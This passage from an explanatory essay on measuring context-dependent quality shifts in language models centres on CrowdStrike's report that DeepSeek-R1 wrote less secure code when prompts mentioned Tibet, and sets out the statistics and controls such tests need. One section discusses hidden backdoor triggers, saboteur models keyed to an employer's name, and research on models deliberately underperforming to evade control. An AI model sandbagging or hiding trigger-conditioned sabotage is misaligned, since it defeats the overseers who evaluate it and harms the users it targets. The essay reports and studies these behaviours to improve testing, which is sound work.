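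Users also suspect hidden downgrades that nobody has documented. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes complaints that Claude had become worse at complex work and speculation that Anthropic had deliberately scaled it back. Goldman reports that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code earlier that year in ways that developers said made it worse. A decline that affects everyone does not depend on context, so a paired test run on a single day would not detect it.

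### Are rare triggers a problem outside the laboratory?

Sceptics can object that researchers have found rare, planted triggers mainly in models they built to have them. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor, but not that ordinary models develop one or that anyone has released a model containing one. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of research by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models could underperform on purpose when prompted to do so. The institute had not yet seen them try to do it spontaneously. (In separate work, AISI, as the institute is known, ran an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting such underperformance.)

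Srivastav and colleagues report examples of all ten of their categories in deployed models. But these categories include vague answers and excessive caution, which are common and need no rare trigger. Their examples don't show that the behaviours are hidden behind particular phrases.

A trigger must appear in real prompts to do harm, but the more often it appears, the more likely someone is to notice it. The most worrying triggers are those that testers seldom use but some group of users includes all the time, such as their employer's name. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs had triggers of this kind. A shift behind such a trigger could seriously harm one organisation while barely changing the model's average score.

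Those who worry about rare triggers reply that the lack of examples in deployed models is weak evidence, because the usual tests would probably miss such triggers. Fable 5 shows that a company can put a hidden, conditional drop in quality into a widely available product. Researchers learned about the drop from the system card rather than from tests, although they had been able to use the model for only a few hours. The results of Clarke and colleagues also suggest that a trigger could arise without an attacker, if harmful examples in the training data happened to share a feature that similar clean examples lacked.

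This reply is reasonable, but it can make the view impossible to refute if every clean result is taken to mean that nobody has tried the right trigger. A fairer test would be to take search methods that reliably find planted triggers in research models and use them on many deployed ones. Finding nothing would be a good reason to worry less, at least about the kinds of trigger those methods can find.

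## Was the changed part of the prompt really irrelevant?

A paired test can show that a modifier changed the score, but a lower score is a fault in the model only if the modifier should have made no difference. CrowdStrike simply states that all its modifiers were irrelevant to its coding tasks, but they include "in a highly sensitive environment" and "for a critical infrastructure system". A careful programmer might well write different code in either case.

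The claim that the modifier is irrelevant can fail in three ways, and each needs its own control. The modifier may change what a good answer is, any added text may have had the same effect, or the modifier may hint at the kind of answer the user wants.

### When the modifier changes what a good answer is

An industrial control system runs equipment such as pumps and valves. An online shop might sensibly lock an account after five wrong passwords, but locking out the operator of a failing pump could be dangerous. A grader that penalises code without a lockout would mark down the control system's code for a sensible choice.

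Even when the changed part of the prompt is relevant, the output should change only in the direction that the context justifies. A highly sensitive environment calls for more secure code, so if mentioning one made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure, that would still be a fault in the model.

One precaution is to put every legitimate consideration into both prompts, so that the modifier adds no relevant information. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether models give different advice to Black and White Americans. Its requests for salary advice gave the job, employer, city, education and experience, so the user's race added no information that should affect the suggested salary. A coding task could similarly list the attacks that the program must withstand. But such a list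 may improve the code under both prompts and hide a shift that users with shorter requests would experience.

A tester can also give both prompts to a second model. If the modifier really changes the task, the second model's score should change too. The tester then subtracts one model's shift from the other's, which economists call a difference-in-differences:

$$D = \Delta_A(m) - \Delta_B(m) = [\,q_A(m) - q_A(0)\,] - [\,q_B(m) - q_B(0)\,]$$

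In an invented example, the phrase "for an industrial control system based in Tibet" raises the percentage of programs with a vulnerability, $q$, from 19% to 27% in model A and from 16% to 21% in model B. The shifts are 8 and 5 points, so their difference $D$ is 3 points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both models equally, such as the special needs of control systems or a grader that is too strict about control programs.

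Subtraction also removes any bias the models share. Both might have learned from the same web pages to write careless code for remote places. If that explains all of model B's 5 points, model A's true quality shift is 8 points and the subtraction has hidden most of it. If the 5 points come entirely from the needs of control systems, the true shift is 3. The comparison alone cannot show which explanation is right. It can also exaggerate a shift if model B writes unusually good code for Tibet. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), which compares models' internal activity rather than their output, acknowledges the same limit. Its method measures how far a model has moved from a reference model, but doesn't establish that either is unbiased.

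The subtraction also assumes that harmless side effects are the same size in both models, but models often differ in how easily they are distracted. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64 such rules, while OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b still solved every puzzle with 128. Subtracting one model's result from the other's would make this difference in distractibility look like a bias. Gupta and colleagues found that every persona helped one coding model, while a second did slightly worse on average with personas, so neither model would have been a suitable baseline for the other.

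The models' baselines also affect the comparison. If model B had gone from 10% to 15%, $D$ would still be 3 points, but B's rate would have risen by 50% and A's by only 42%. Which model shifted more would then depend on whether the tester measures the change in percentage points or relative to the baseline. Choosing a comparison model with a similar baseline mostly avoids this problem. CrowdStrike had such a model. Lawfare gives a rate of 16% without modifiers for a Western open-source model, close to R1's 19%, but CrowdStrike did not publish that model's rates with the modifiers.

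Testers sometimes report that a modifier had a significant effect in one model but not in another, without subtracting one effect from the other. That does not show that the models differ. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) estimates the difference directly. In one comparison, a change of prompt raised a measure of agreement with real survey answers by 0.080 in a GPT model and 0.014 in a Claude model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.172 in GPT's favour to 0.045 in Claude's, which includes zero.

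### When any added text would do the same

A placebo modifier separates the effect of adding text from the effect of the feature under test. If $p$ is the placebo, the total change splits into two parts:

$$q(m) - q(0) = [\,q(p) - q(0)\,] + [\,q(m) - q(p)\,]$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding the placebo, and the second is the effect of replacing it with the real modifier. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used this split to study whether a user's biased reasoning makes a model's decisions more biased. They gave eight models the same decisions with no earlier message from the user, with a neutral message, and with a message that showed a bias such as overoptimistic planning. The table gives the average strength of the models' own bias, where 0 means none:

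| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message | Total effect | Effect of the biased content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 | +0.051 | −0.035 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 | +0.030 | −0.028 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 | +0.034 | +0.009 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 | −0.064 | +0.037 |

Any message made Llama more biased, and a biased message did so less than a neutral one. Without the neutral message, a tester would have concluded that biased users make Llama more biased. The total effect and the content effect had opposite signs in six of the eight models, although in one of the six the content effect was small enough to be due to chance. These results concern biased decisions rather than drops in quality, but a test for quality shifts could go wrong in the same way without a placebo.

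If we split CrowdStrike's published rates the same way, at most 4.4 of the 8.2 points could be due to the mention of Tibet, and naming any other place might produce some of those 4.4 points too.

Length alone probably matters little for a phrase as short as "based in Tibet". *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added irrelevant text to short inputs, increasing their average length from about 136 tokens to 326, and found no substantial change in performance. Length is a greater concern for a long biography or a set of attached files. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports performance drops of at least 7.9% in two models given 30,000 tokens of padding, even though the models could not attend to it.

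The choice of padding can matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 59.1% of exam questions correctly with no padding, 57.5% after about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% after the same amount of blank space. A tester who used blank space as the placebo might attribute the drop to length, even though the same length of neutral text had little effect.

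*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of matching length as a standard control. That is a reasonable minimum, but random text differs from a real modifier in more than its meaning. It also looks less like part of the task than a phrase about the client does. This matters because distractors do the most harm when they resemble the information a model needs, according to *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026). *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that similar distractors also lead to longer reasoning, apparently because the model checks whether they are useful.

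A good placebo should therefore be as plausible and as surprising as the modifier. Commenting on CrowdStrike's results, a Slashdot user suggested that R1 might waste as much reasoning on why a to-do list app was for the Monty Python film crew as on why it was for Falun Gong. If the code written for the film crew were equally insecure, politics would be a poor explanation for the flaws.

Placebos can also affect a model's behaviour. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave an AI trading agent either regular reminders of its investment style or legal boilerplate of the same length in the same place. The boilerplate changed the agent's behaviour slightly but detectably, while the reminders had about ten times as much effect. Testers should report the scores for the neutral prompt, the placebo and the modifier, so that readers can see how large the placebo's effect was.

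### One feature in several wordings

A placebo cannot show whether a model reacted to Tibet or to the exact words "based in Tibet". To find out, the tester needs to convey the same feature in several ways, such as naming Lhasa or giving a Tibetan postal address.

Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race by a first name, by dialect, by earlier conversations or by stating it outright. They measured how each signal changed the answers to individual questions, compared with no signal, and how closely those changes matched across signals (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match). The changes produced by names and by outright statements matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. The changes produced by dialect had a correlation of only 0.49 with those produced by the other signals.

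The type of signal mattered more than the race it conveyed. The changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the signal type was the same, but the changes for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when the type differed. For legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some types of signal and White users with others, so a study that used only one type could have reached either conclusion.

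Dialect is a special case because it rewrites the request itself, so the model might react to unfamiliar grammar rather than to race. But even rewording that preserves the meaning can affect the results. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote each of their coding prompts in three ways with the same meaning. For one category of flaw, the average vulnerability rate across ten models was 18.4% with the original wording and 23.7% with one of the alternatives. That 5.3-point gap is larger than the 4.4-point gap between control systems in general and those in Tibet. Most of the other differences between wordings were smaller.

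### When the modifier hints at what the user wants

A model has to infer how much detail a user wants, and a modifier can change that inference. The group that independently tried and failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result in 2026 had this problem in another experiment, which tested whether models do worse work for people who reveal bad intentions. In an early version, a typical malicious user wanted research for a racist tweet, while the control user was writing a professional report. A model could give the malicious user less detail because any tweet needs less than a report.

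The solution was to match the two prompts almost sentence by sentence. In one pair, the user says their 76-year-old husband woke up slurring his words and drooling. The malicious version adds that the user noticed the symptoms while sorting fake receipts for charity donations they had been pocketing. In the control, the user noticed them while sorting pledge receipts for a charity drive they were organising. Both versions ask the same medical question and include an irrelevant detail of similar length about charity paperwork.

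The researchers wrote such pairs for 494 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical advice that awards or deducts points according to a list of criteria for each question. They ran everything four times with different random seeds. They excluded refusals, including partial ones, and replies that gave ethics as much space as medicine. When they excluded a reply to one version, they dropped the other version of that question too. They also tried three other kinds of task:

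| Task | Lower for malicious users | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Number of useful points, and so the HealthBench score | Accuracy of the advice given |
| Literature reviews from memory | Papers cited and claims made, but not in every case | Share of papers that exist and of claims they support |
| Multiple-choice questions about weapons | Nothing | Share of correct answers |
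| Code to train a statistical model | Nothing | Error of the trained model |

In the medical test, a model might tell a malicious user about four drugs and the control user about six. When the two replies contradicted each other, neither was more likely to be right. The one exception among the multiple-choice results was that two Llama models more often put their answers in the wrong format for malicious users, but their correctly formatted answers were just as accurate.

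The medical effect was small, and HealthBench tends to reward longer answers, but the experiment rules out more explanations than most. Models that other developers had modified not to refuse showed similar results, so hidden partial refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The coding test deserves less weight because the researchers describe it as small and low-effort, and it measured how well a trained model performed rather than whether the code was secure.

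The replies to malicious users were shorter, but adjusting the scores for length can mislead. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) explains that when a modifier changes the length of a reply and the length changes the score, length is part of the modifier's effect. Adjusting for it removes some of the shift the tester set out to measure. An adjusted score can still show whether a reply is bad for its length, so it is worth reporting separately. The persona study kept only pairs whose replies were within about 20% of the same length, and also adjusted the scores statistically. One apparent drop in quality disappeared after the adjustment.

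Some people would also say that a user's bad character is relevant. English barristers must take any case they are competent and free to handle, for a proper fee, whatever they think of the client. One could hold models to the same rule or be content for criminals to get less help. The medical example favours the barristers' rule, because it is the husband who needs advice, not the spouse who stole from the charity.

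### What refusals do to the remaining scores

If a model refuses some kinds of task more than others, excluding refusals changes the mix of tasks left. In this invented example, a model does equally good work with and without the modifier, but refuses most of the hard tasks when the modifier is present:

| Tasks | Secure with neutral prompt | Answered with modifier | Secure with modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
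| 50 easy | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 50 hard | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| All 100 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 60 | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The modifier appears to improve the code by 13 points, although its only effect was to cause refusals. If the model had refused mainly easy tasks, the modifier would appear to make the code worse.

Dropping both members of a pair, as the malicious-user experiment did, solves this problem. On the 60 tasks that the model answered under both prompts, the expected number of secure programs would be 50 under either prompt. But each model is then scored on its own set of tasks, so the researchers warn against comparing scores between models. A difference-in-differences should use only tasks that both models answered under both prompts.

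Comparing matched tasks can still give a biased result. Suppose R1 reacts to the words "Falun Gong" in some runs but not in others, and that when it reacts, it either refuses or writes worse code. The remaining programs will come disproportionately from runs in which it didn't react, so the test will understate how much the words affect the code when R1 reacts to them.

A tester can at least calculate how large the bias could be. If a model refuses a share $r$ of requests and a share $v$ of its answers are vulnerable, the rate without refusals would have been somewhere between

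$$(1-r)\,v \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)\,v + r$$

The lower figure is correct if every refused program would have been secure, and the upper one if all of them would have been vulnerable. The range between them is as wide as the refusal rate. At 2% refusals it is narrow enough to ignore in most tests, but at R1's 45% for Falun Gong it covers almost half the scale.

CrowdStrike does not explain how it counted refusals. For the Islamic State, Tom's Hardware reports that R1 refused 61% of requests and that 42.1% of its control-system code contained flaws. If both figures describe the same requests, CrowdStrike cannot have counted refusals as secure, because only 39% of the responses contained code. It probably left refusals out, in which case the formula gives a range of 16% to 77%. The 22.8% rate for control systems in general falls within that range, so the figures alone cannot prove that the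 group's name made R1's code worse.

These limits are deliberately extreme, and reasonable assumptions can narrow them. If the refused programs would have been at least as flawed as the ones R1 wrote, the true rate is at least 42.1%. CrowdStrike could also check directly by grading the pieces of code that R1 sometimes wrote in its reasoning before refusing.

Testers should also compare refusals separately. Martorell and colleagues count the prompts that a model refuses only under one condition ($b$) and only under the other ($c$), and calculate $(b-c)/(b+c)$. If a model refuses 30 prompts only with the modifier and 10 only without it, the result is 0.5. Counts of 3 and 1 would also give 0.5, so testers should report the counts as well.

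### Insecure code in the same project

Coding agents, which find and edit files on their own, read much more than the user's request. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tests whether flaws elsewhere in a project affect the new code an agent writes. The rest of the project lies outside the request, but it is hard to call irrelevant, because developers usually want new code to fit in with the old.

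In one experiment, an agent added a web application to a folder in each of 96 tasks. The folder was either empty or held secure or insecure versions of other finished applications, which the new one did not depend on. The researchers used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, and checked the new applications with functional tests and real attacks. Compared with an empty folder, a folder of insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and a folder of secure ones raised it by 4.4.

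The other experiment added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the three models and used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a known memory flaw had occurred and asked the agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. On average, the rate of secure code was 35.4 percentage points higher when the similar code contained the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 91% with the check and 42% without it.

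These comparisons are very well controlled because the secure and insecure projects have nearly the same length, subject and style, and differ mainly in a few security fixes. For the C and C++ tasks, Sun and colleagues also confirmed that their edits elsewhere neither removed the original flaw nor created a new way to trigger it.

The researchers then gave agents neighbouring applications whose flaws could not occur in the new application. Security changed little and in no consistent direction, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style. So the agents were copying particular patterns that fitted the task, not simply writing worse code because the code around it was bad. When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their vulnerable code, 76.5% of the explanations cited similar code elsewhere in the project. When asked to look for bugs instead, the agents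 found the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

Whether this is a context-dependent quality shift depends on which score the tester uses. An agent has good reason to change how it names variables or organises files to suit existing code, so a difference in style would not be a fault. But existing code does not justify leaving out a safety check, unless the user has asked for an exact imitation. A tester can therefore treat the surrounding code as relevant to style but not to security, and apply the metamorphic relation only to the security score.

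The distinction is less clear when the user asks the agent to follow the project's conventions, as many developers do. That instruction widened the gap in C and C++ for all five models, to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that copies a missing check is then following its instructions too literally, but the fault lies partly in the instructions. Telling agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the web tasks, it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the agents seem to have become warier of all existing code rather than better at spotting its flaws.

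## Is the difference larger than chance?

Even when a modifier is irrelevant, the scores with and without it will differ a little by chance. CrowdStrike's main result is a good worked example. The rate of vulnerable code was 19% with no modifier and 27.2% when the modifier described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike has not published its significance test or any p-values, so outsiders have to reconstruct the calculation from these rates.

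### Treating every output as independent

Each rate comes from 250 outputs, five for each of 50 tasks. The simplest calculation treats these as 250 unrelated events, like coin tosses. If a share $p$ of outputs is vulnerable, a single yes/no score has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays from the true value by chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81 + 0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.0375$$

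or 3.75 percentage points. The measured difference of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors, a ratio that statisticians call $z$. If the modifier had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. This gives a p-value of 0.03, which passes the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the true effect could be trivial or could nearly double the rate.

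Almost half of this uncertainty comes from the baseline. CrowdStrike collected 250 outputs for the neutral prompt, no more than for any other version, and compared all 120 modified versions with them. If those 250 outputs contained too few flaws by chance, every modifier would look more harmful than it is. The earlier estimate that harmless modifiers would produce a rate of 27.2% only about 11% of the time treated the 19% baseline rate as exact, which makes the Tibet result look stronger than it is.

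A common rule for comparing $k$ treatments with one control is to give the control $\sqrt{k}$ times as many samples as each treatment, which here means about 11 times as many. This would add 2,500 requests to the number CrowdStrike sent, an increase of 8%. If the rates stayed the same, $z$ would rise from 2.2 to 2.8.

### Comparing results on the same tasks

The simple calculation also ignores that both prompts used the same tasks. Gupta and colleagues' test of Gemini shows how much this can matter. With the Indian non-binary junior persona, Gemini solved 38 fewer of the 1,055 problems. If the two success rates (67.6% and 64.0%) came from different sets of problems, the p-value would be 0.08, which is not significant.

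But the two prompts gave different results on only 118 problems, 78 in favour of the neutral prompt and 40 in favour of the persona. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard method for paired yes/no scores. It ignores the problems on which the results agree and asks whether the disagreements split evenly:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(78-40)^2}{78+40} \approx 12.2$$

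If the persona had no effect, a value this large would turn up about once in 2,000 tests. Pairing therefore turns data that looked inconclusive into strong evidence of an effect. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives 11.6. The approximation is less reliable when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, then switches to an exact calculation.

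McNemar's test needs one output per task from each prompt, so it does not suit CrowdStrike's data. There is no reason to match the first neutral output with the first Tibetan one. Instead, the tester can average the five scores for each task under each prompt and analyse the 50 paired differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that works equally well for two prompts. With $N$ tasks and $K$ outputs per task, the variance of the estimated shift is

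$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\,\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_m^2}{K}\,\right], \qquad \omega^2 = v_0 + v_m - 2r\sqrt{v_0 v_m}$$

The terms $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$ measure how much the outputs for a single task vary under each prompt. The terms $v_0$ and $v_m$ measure how much the true rates vary between tasks, and $r$ is the correlation between tasks' true rates under the two prompts. If the same tasks are hard under both prompts, $r$ is close to 1 and most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The remaining variation, $\omega^2$, is how much the size of the shift varies from task to task.

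Wang calls the two parts of the formula data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it. Prediction noise comes from the randomness of the outputs, so generating more outputs per task also reduces it. Someone who wants to know only whether mentioning Tibet affects these 50 tasks can ignore data noise. CrowdStrike's claim is about R1's code in general, so both kinds of noise matter.

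Fifty tasks is also a small number for standard error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the normal approximation tends to make error bars much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. One alternative is a permutation test, which Chandrahas's library includes. The test randomly flips the sign of each task's difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

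### Five outputs from one task are not five independent results

If a model usually stores passwords safely, five attempts at the same password task will mostly succeed, and they provide less information than attempts at five different tasks. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between tasks. For a single average, the clustering of outputs within tasks multiplies the variance by the design effect:

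$$D = 1 + (K-1)\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Mustahsan and colleagues measured $\rho$ for AI agents answering research questions, mostly with 64 attempts per question, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. With five outputs per task, the design effect at those values would be between 2.2 and 4.1. At $\rho = 0.5$ it would be 3, so 250 outputs would be worth only about 83 independent ones. (Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that divides by the total number of outputs, which would be correct only if $\rho$ were zero.)

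Pairing cancels some or all of this loss. If the scores vary by about the same amount under both prompts, Miller's formula reduces to the simple variance multiplied by

$$D_{\text{paired}} = 1 + \rho\,[\,K(1-r) - 1\,]$$

With $r = 0$ this is the ordinary design effect. The table applies it to the Tibet result, assuming that $\rho$ is 0.5:

| Correlation between prompts, $r$ | Design effect | $z$ | p-value |
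|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.002 |

At $r = 0.8$, pairing reduces the uncertainty by exactly as much as clustering increases it, so the simple calculation happens to be right. Only CrowdStrike has the data to work out the real values of $\rho$ and $r$. The last row also gives the answer to the narrower question about these 50 tasks, because data noise is zero in both cases.

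Tasks can form clusters too. CrowdStrike's 50 came from ten areas of security, and five tasks about cryptography may have a lot in common. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Qiu measured a similar effect with GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many versions of each question from a template. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Clustering was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects. The typical $\rho$ was 0.034 for projects, compared with 0.74 for templates. Grouping CrowdStrike's tasks into ten areas therefore adds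 little uncertainty to the score if the tasks within each area are as varied as real programming tasks, but a lot if they are variations on one exercise.

### More tasks or more outputs?

A tester with a fixed number of requests can reduce data noise by spreading them over more tasks. Prediction noise stays the same because it depends only on the total number of outputs. Mustahsan and colleagues make this point for a single average, and it also holds for paired differences under Miller's formula. With 250 outputs per prompt, $\rho = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$, the standard error is 4.6 points for 25 tasks, 3.75 for 50 and 2.9 for 250. Using more tasks lowers the standard error unless the modifier shifts every task by the same amount.

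In practice, tasks are expensive because someone has to write them and decide how to grade them. Another output costs very little. When the tasks are fixed, sampling more outputs can help a great deal, since Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of models. Miller gives an example with 198 questions of widely varying difficulty. Increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference that the test would usually detect from about 13 points to 7. (Miller's own figure is 7.5, because the paper sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9 when its assumptions imply 1/12.)

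Generating more outputs per task reduces the standard error only up to a point. In the CrowdStrike example, the standard error would still be about 2.7 points with unlimited outputs per task, because there are only 50 tasks.

The same limit applies if CrowdStrike pools its results for "based in Tibet" across clients. Pooling would add a lot of statistical power and give a precise estimate for these 50 tasks, but the estimate for coding in general would be less precise if the effect varies widely from task to task.

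### How large a shift could the test miss?

The minimum detectable effect of a test with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach significance plus another 0.84 to reach it in four tests out of five. With 250 independent outputs per prompt and a baseline of 19%, this is almost 11 percentage points, so CrowdStrike's design could easily have missed an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported.

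If the true rates were exactly 19% and 27.2%, a repeat of the same size would find a significant difference about 59% of the time. The number of outputs per prompt needed for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.154 + 0.198)}{0.082^2} \approx 410$$

Card and colleagues warn against using an experiment's own result to calculate its power. Significant results from weak tests tend to exaggerate the true effect, so the 59% power estimate is probably too high. If the true rise were half as large, the power would be only about 20%. A better method is to decide on the smallest shift that would matter to users, then choose a sample size that can detect it.

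Language researchers have often used test sets too small to detect the improvements they typically claim. Card and colleagues found this problem in three of the test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tests that was popular at the time. One of them, MRPC, had 1,725 examples and could reliably detect only gains of at least 1.6 points over the best existing model, but the gains that papers reported on it averaged 0.6 points.

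When a design is too complicated for a power formula, the tester can estimate power by simulation. The tester writes a program that generates simulated results with a shift of a chosen size, then runs the planned analysis on thousands of these datasets. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. A simulation can include everything the real test will have, such as several outputs per task, related tasks and corrections for multiple comparisons.

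### Correcting for 120 comparisons

A 5% significance threshold limits the rate of false alarms for a single comparison, not for a whole set. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which reduced the false alarms in that simulation to 4%. For CrowdStrike's 120 comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The Tibet result's p-value of 0.03 is far above that. R1 would have had to write vulnerable code about 33% of the time for the result to pass. None of the p-values in the pairing table would pass either. The result could pass if $\rho$ were above about 0.6 and the shift were nearly identical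 on every task, but CrowdStrike has published nothing that would show this.

The correction also makes real effects much harder to detect. If the true rates equal the measured ones, the correction cuts the test's power from 59% to 9%, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,000 outputs per prompt. A non-significant result on the corrected test is therefore weak evidence that mentioning Tibet has no effect.

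Two other methods are less severe. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with a slightly looser one, and so on until one fails. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It compares the $k$-th smallest of $M$ p-values with $0.05k/M$, finds the largest that passes, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. Here is an invented example with five modifiers:

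| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Passes (0.010) | Passes (0.010) | Passes (0.010) |
| 0.011 | Fails (0.010) | Passes (0.0125) | Passes (0.020) |
| 0.018 | Fails (0.010) | Fails (0.0167) | Passes (0.030) |
| 0.034 | Fails (0.010) | Not tested | Passes (0.040) |
| 0.210 | Fails (0.010) | Not tested | Fails (0.050) |

False-discovery control suits a tester who wants a list of modifiers worth further study and can accept a few mistakes. Holm's method is better for a public claim that a particular phrase makes code less secure. The Tibet result would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg test only if about 70 of the 120 comparisons had p-values at least as small.

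A correction for multiple comparisons has to count those the tester made but did not publish. Chandrahas reanalysed a table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam with 14,042 questions, to test whether each model's lead over the next one down was larger than chance. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs, not just the eight neighbouring ones, and three of the eight gaps were not significant. Chandrahas had only overall scores and so could not run a paired analysis, which might have confirmed more of the gaps. Mandujano Reyes had paired data for six models on another exam, and found five significant differences among 15 pairs before correction and three afterwards.

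CrowdStrike may not have needed to correct for 120 comparisons, but it has not said which comparisons it planned. If it chose the Tibetan control system as its only main comparison before seeing results, the usual threshold of 0.05 applies. If it planned to test each of its eight places and groups, pooled over clients, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.006.

### Explore first, then confirm

Testers often don't know in advance which modifiers matter. They can try many, choose the most suspicious, and then test only those on new data. In the second test, they need to correct for multiple comparisons only across the shortlisted modifiers, and having picked the largest results earlier doesn't inflate the new estimates.

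Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied whether further training changes a model's tendency to behave well. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour. One of the clearest changes was in self-interest, where good answers fell by about 18 points after training on harmful advice. When Kaplan repeated the test with new questions about self-interest, the drop was 12 points. The two results are consistent because the first estimate was so uncertain (its interval ran from about 7 to 30 points), but without the second test, Kaplan would have reported the larger figure.

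For CrowdStrike, this approach would also require far fewer outputs than making the original test big enough. Confirming five modifiers at a threshold of 0.01, with 80% power to detect an 8.2-point rise, takes about 620 outputs per prompt, or about 3,700 including the baseline. Testing all 120 to the Bonferroni standard takes more than 120,000. However, a modifier with a real effect may miss the shortlist because of an unlucky first result.

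The confirmation should use new tasks as well as new outputs, because the shortlist might contain modifiers that matter only for the original 50 tasks.

### Showing that a shift is small

Sceptics who want to show that there is no effect need a different kind of test, because a non-significant result doesn't prove it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating such a result as proof "one of the most widespread and problematic misinterpretations in the scientific literature".

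An equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a version called two one-sided tests. The tester chooses the smallest shift that would matter, such as 3 points in either direction, then runs one test for whether the data rule out a rise that large and another for whether they rule out a fall that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that any shift is smaller than 3 points. A quick way to run both tests is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

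Kroiz and Singh's failed replication would not have passed a useful test of this kind. With 100 programs per modifier and a vulnerability rate of 85% under both prompts, the 90% interval for the difference would have extended about 8 percentage points either way if the outputs were independent.

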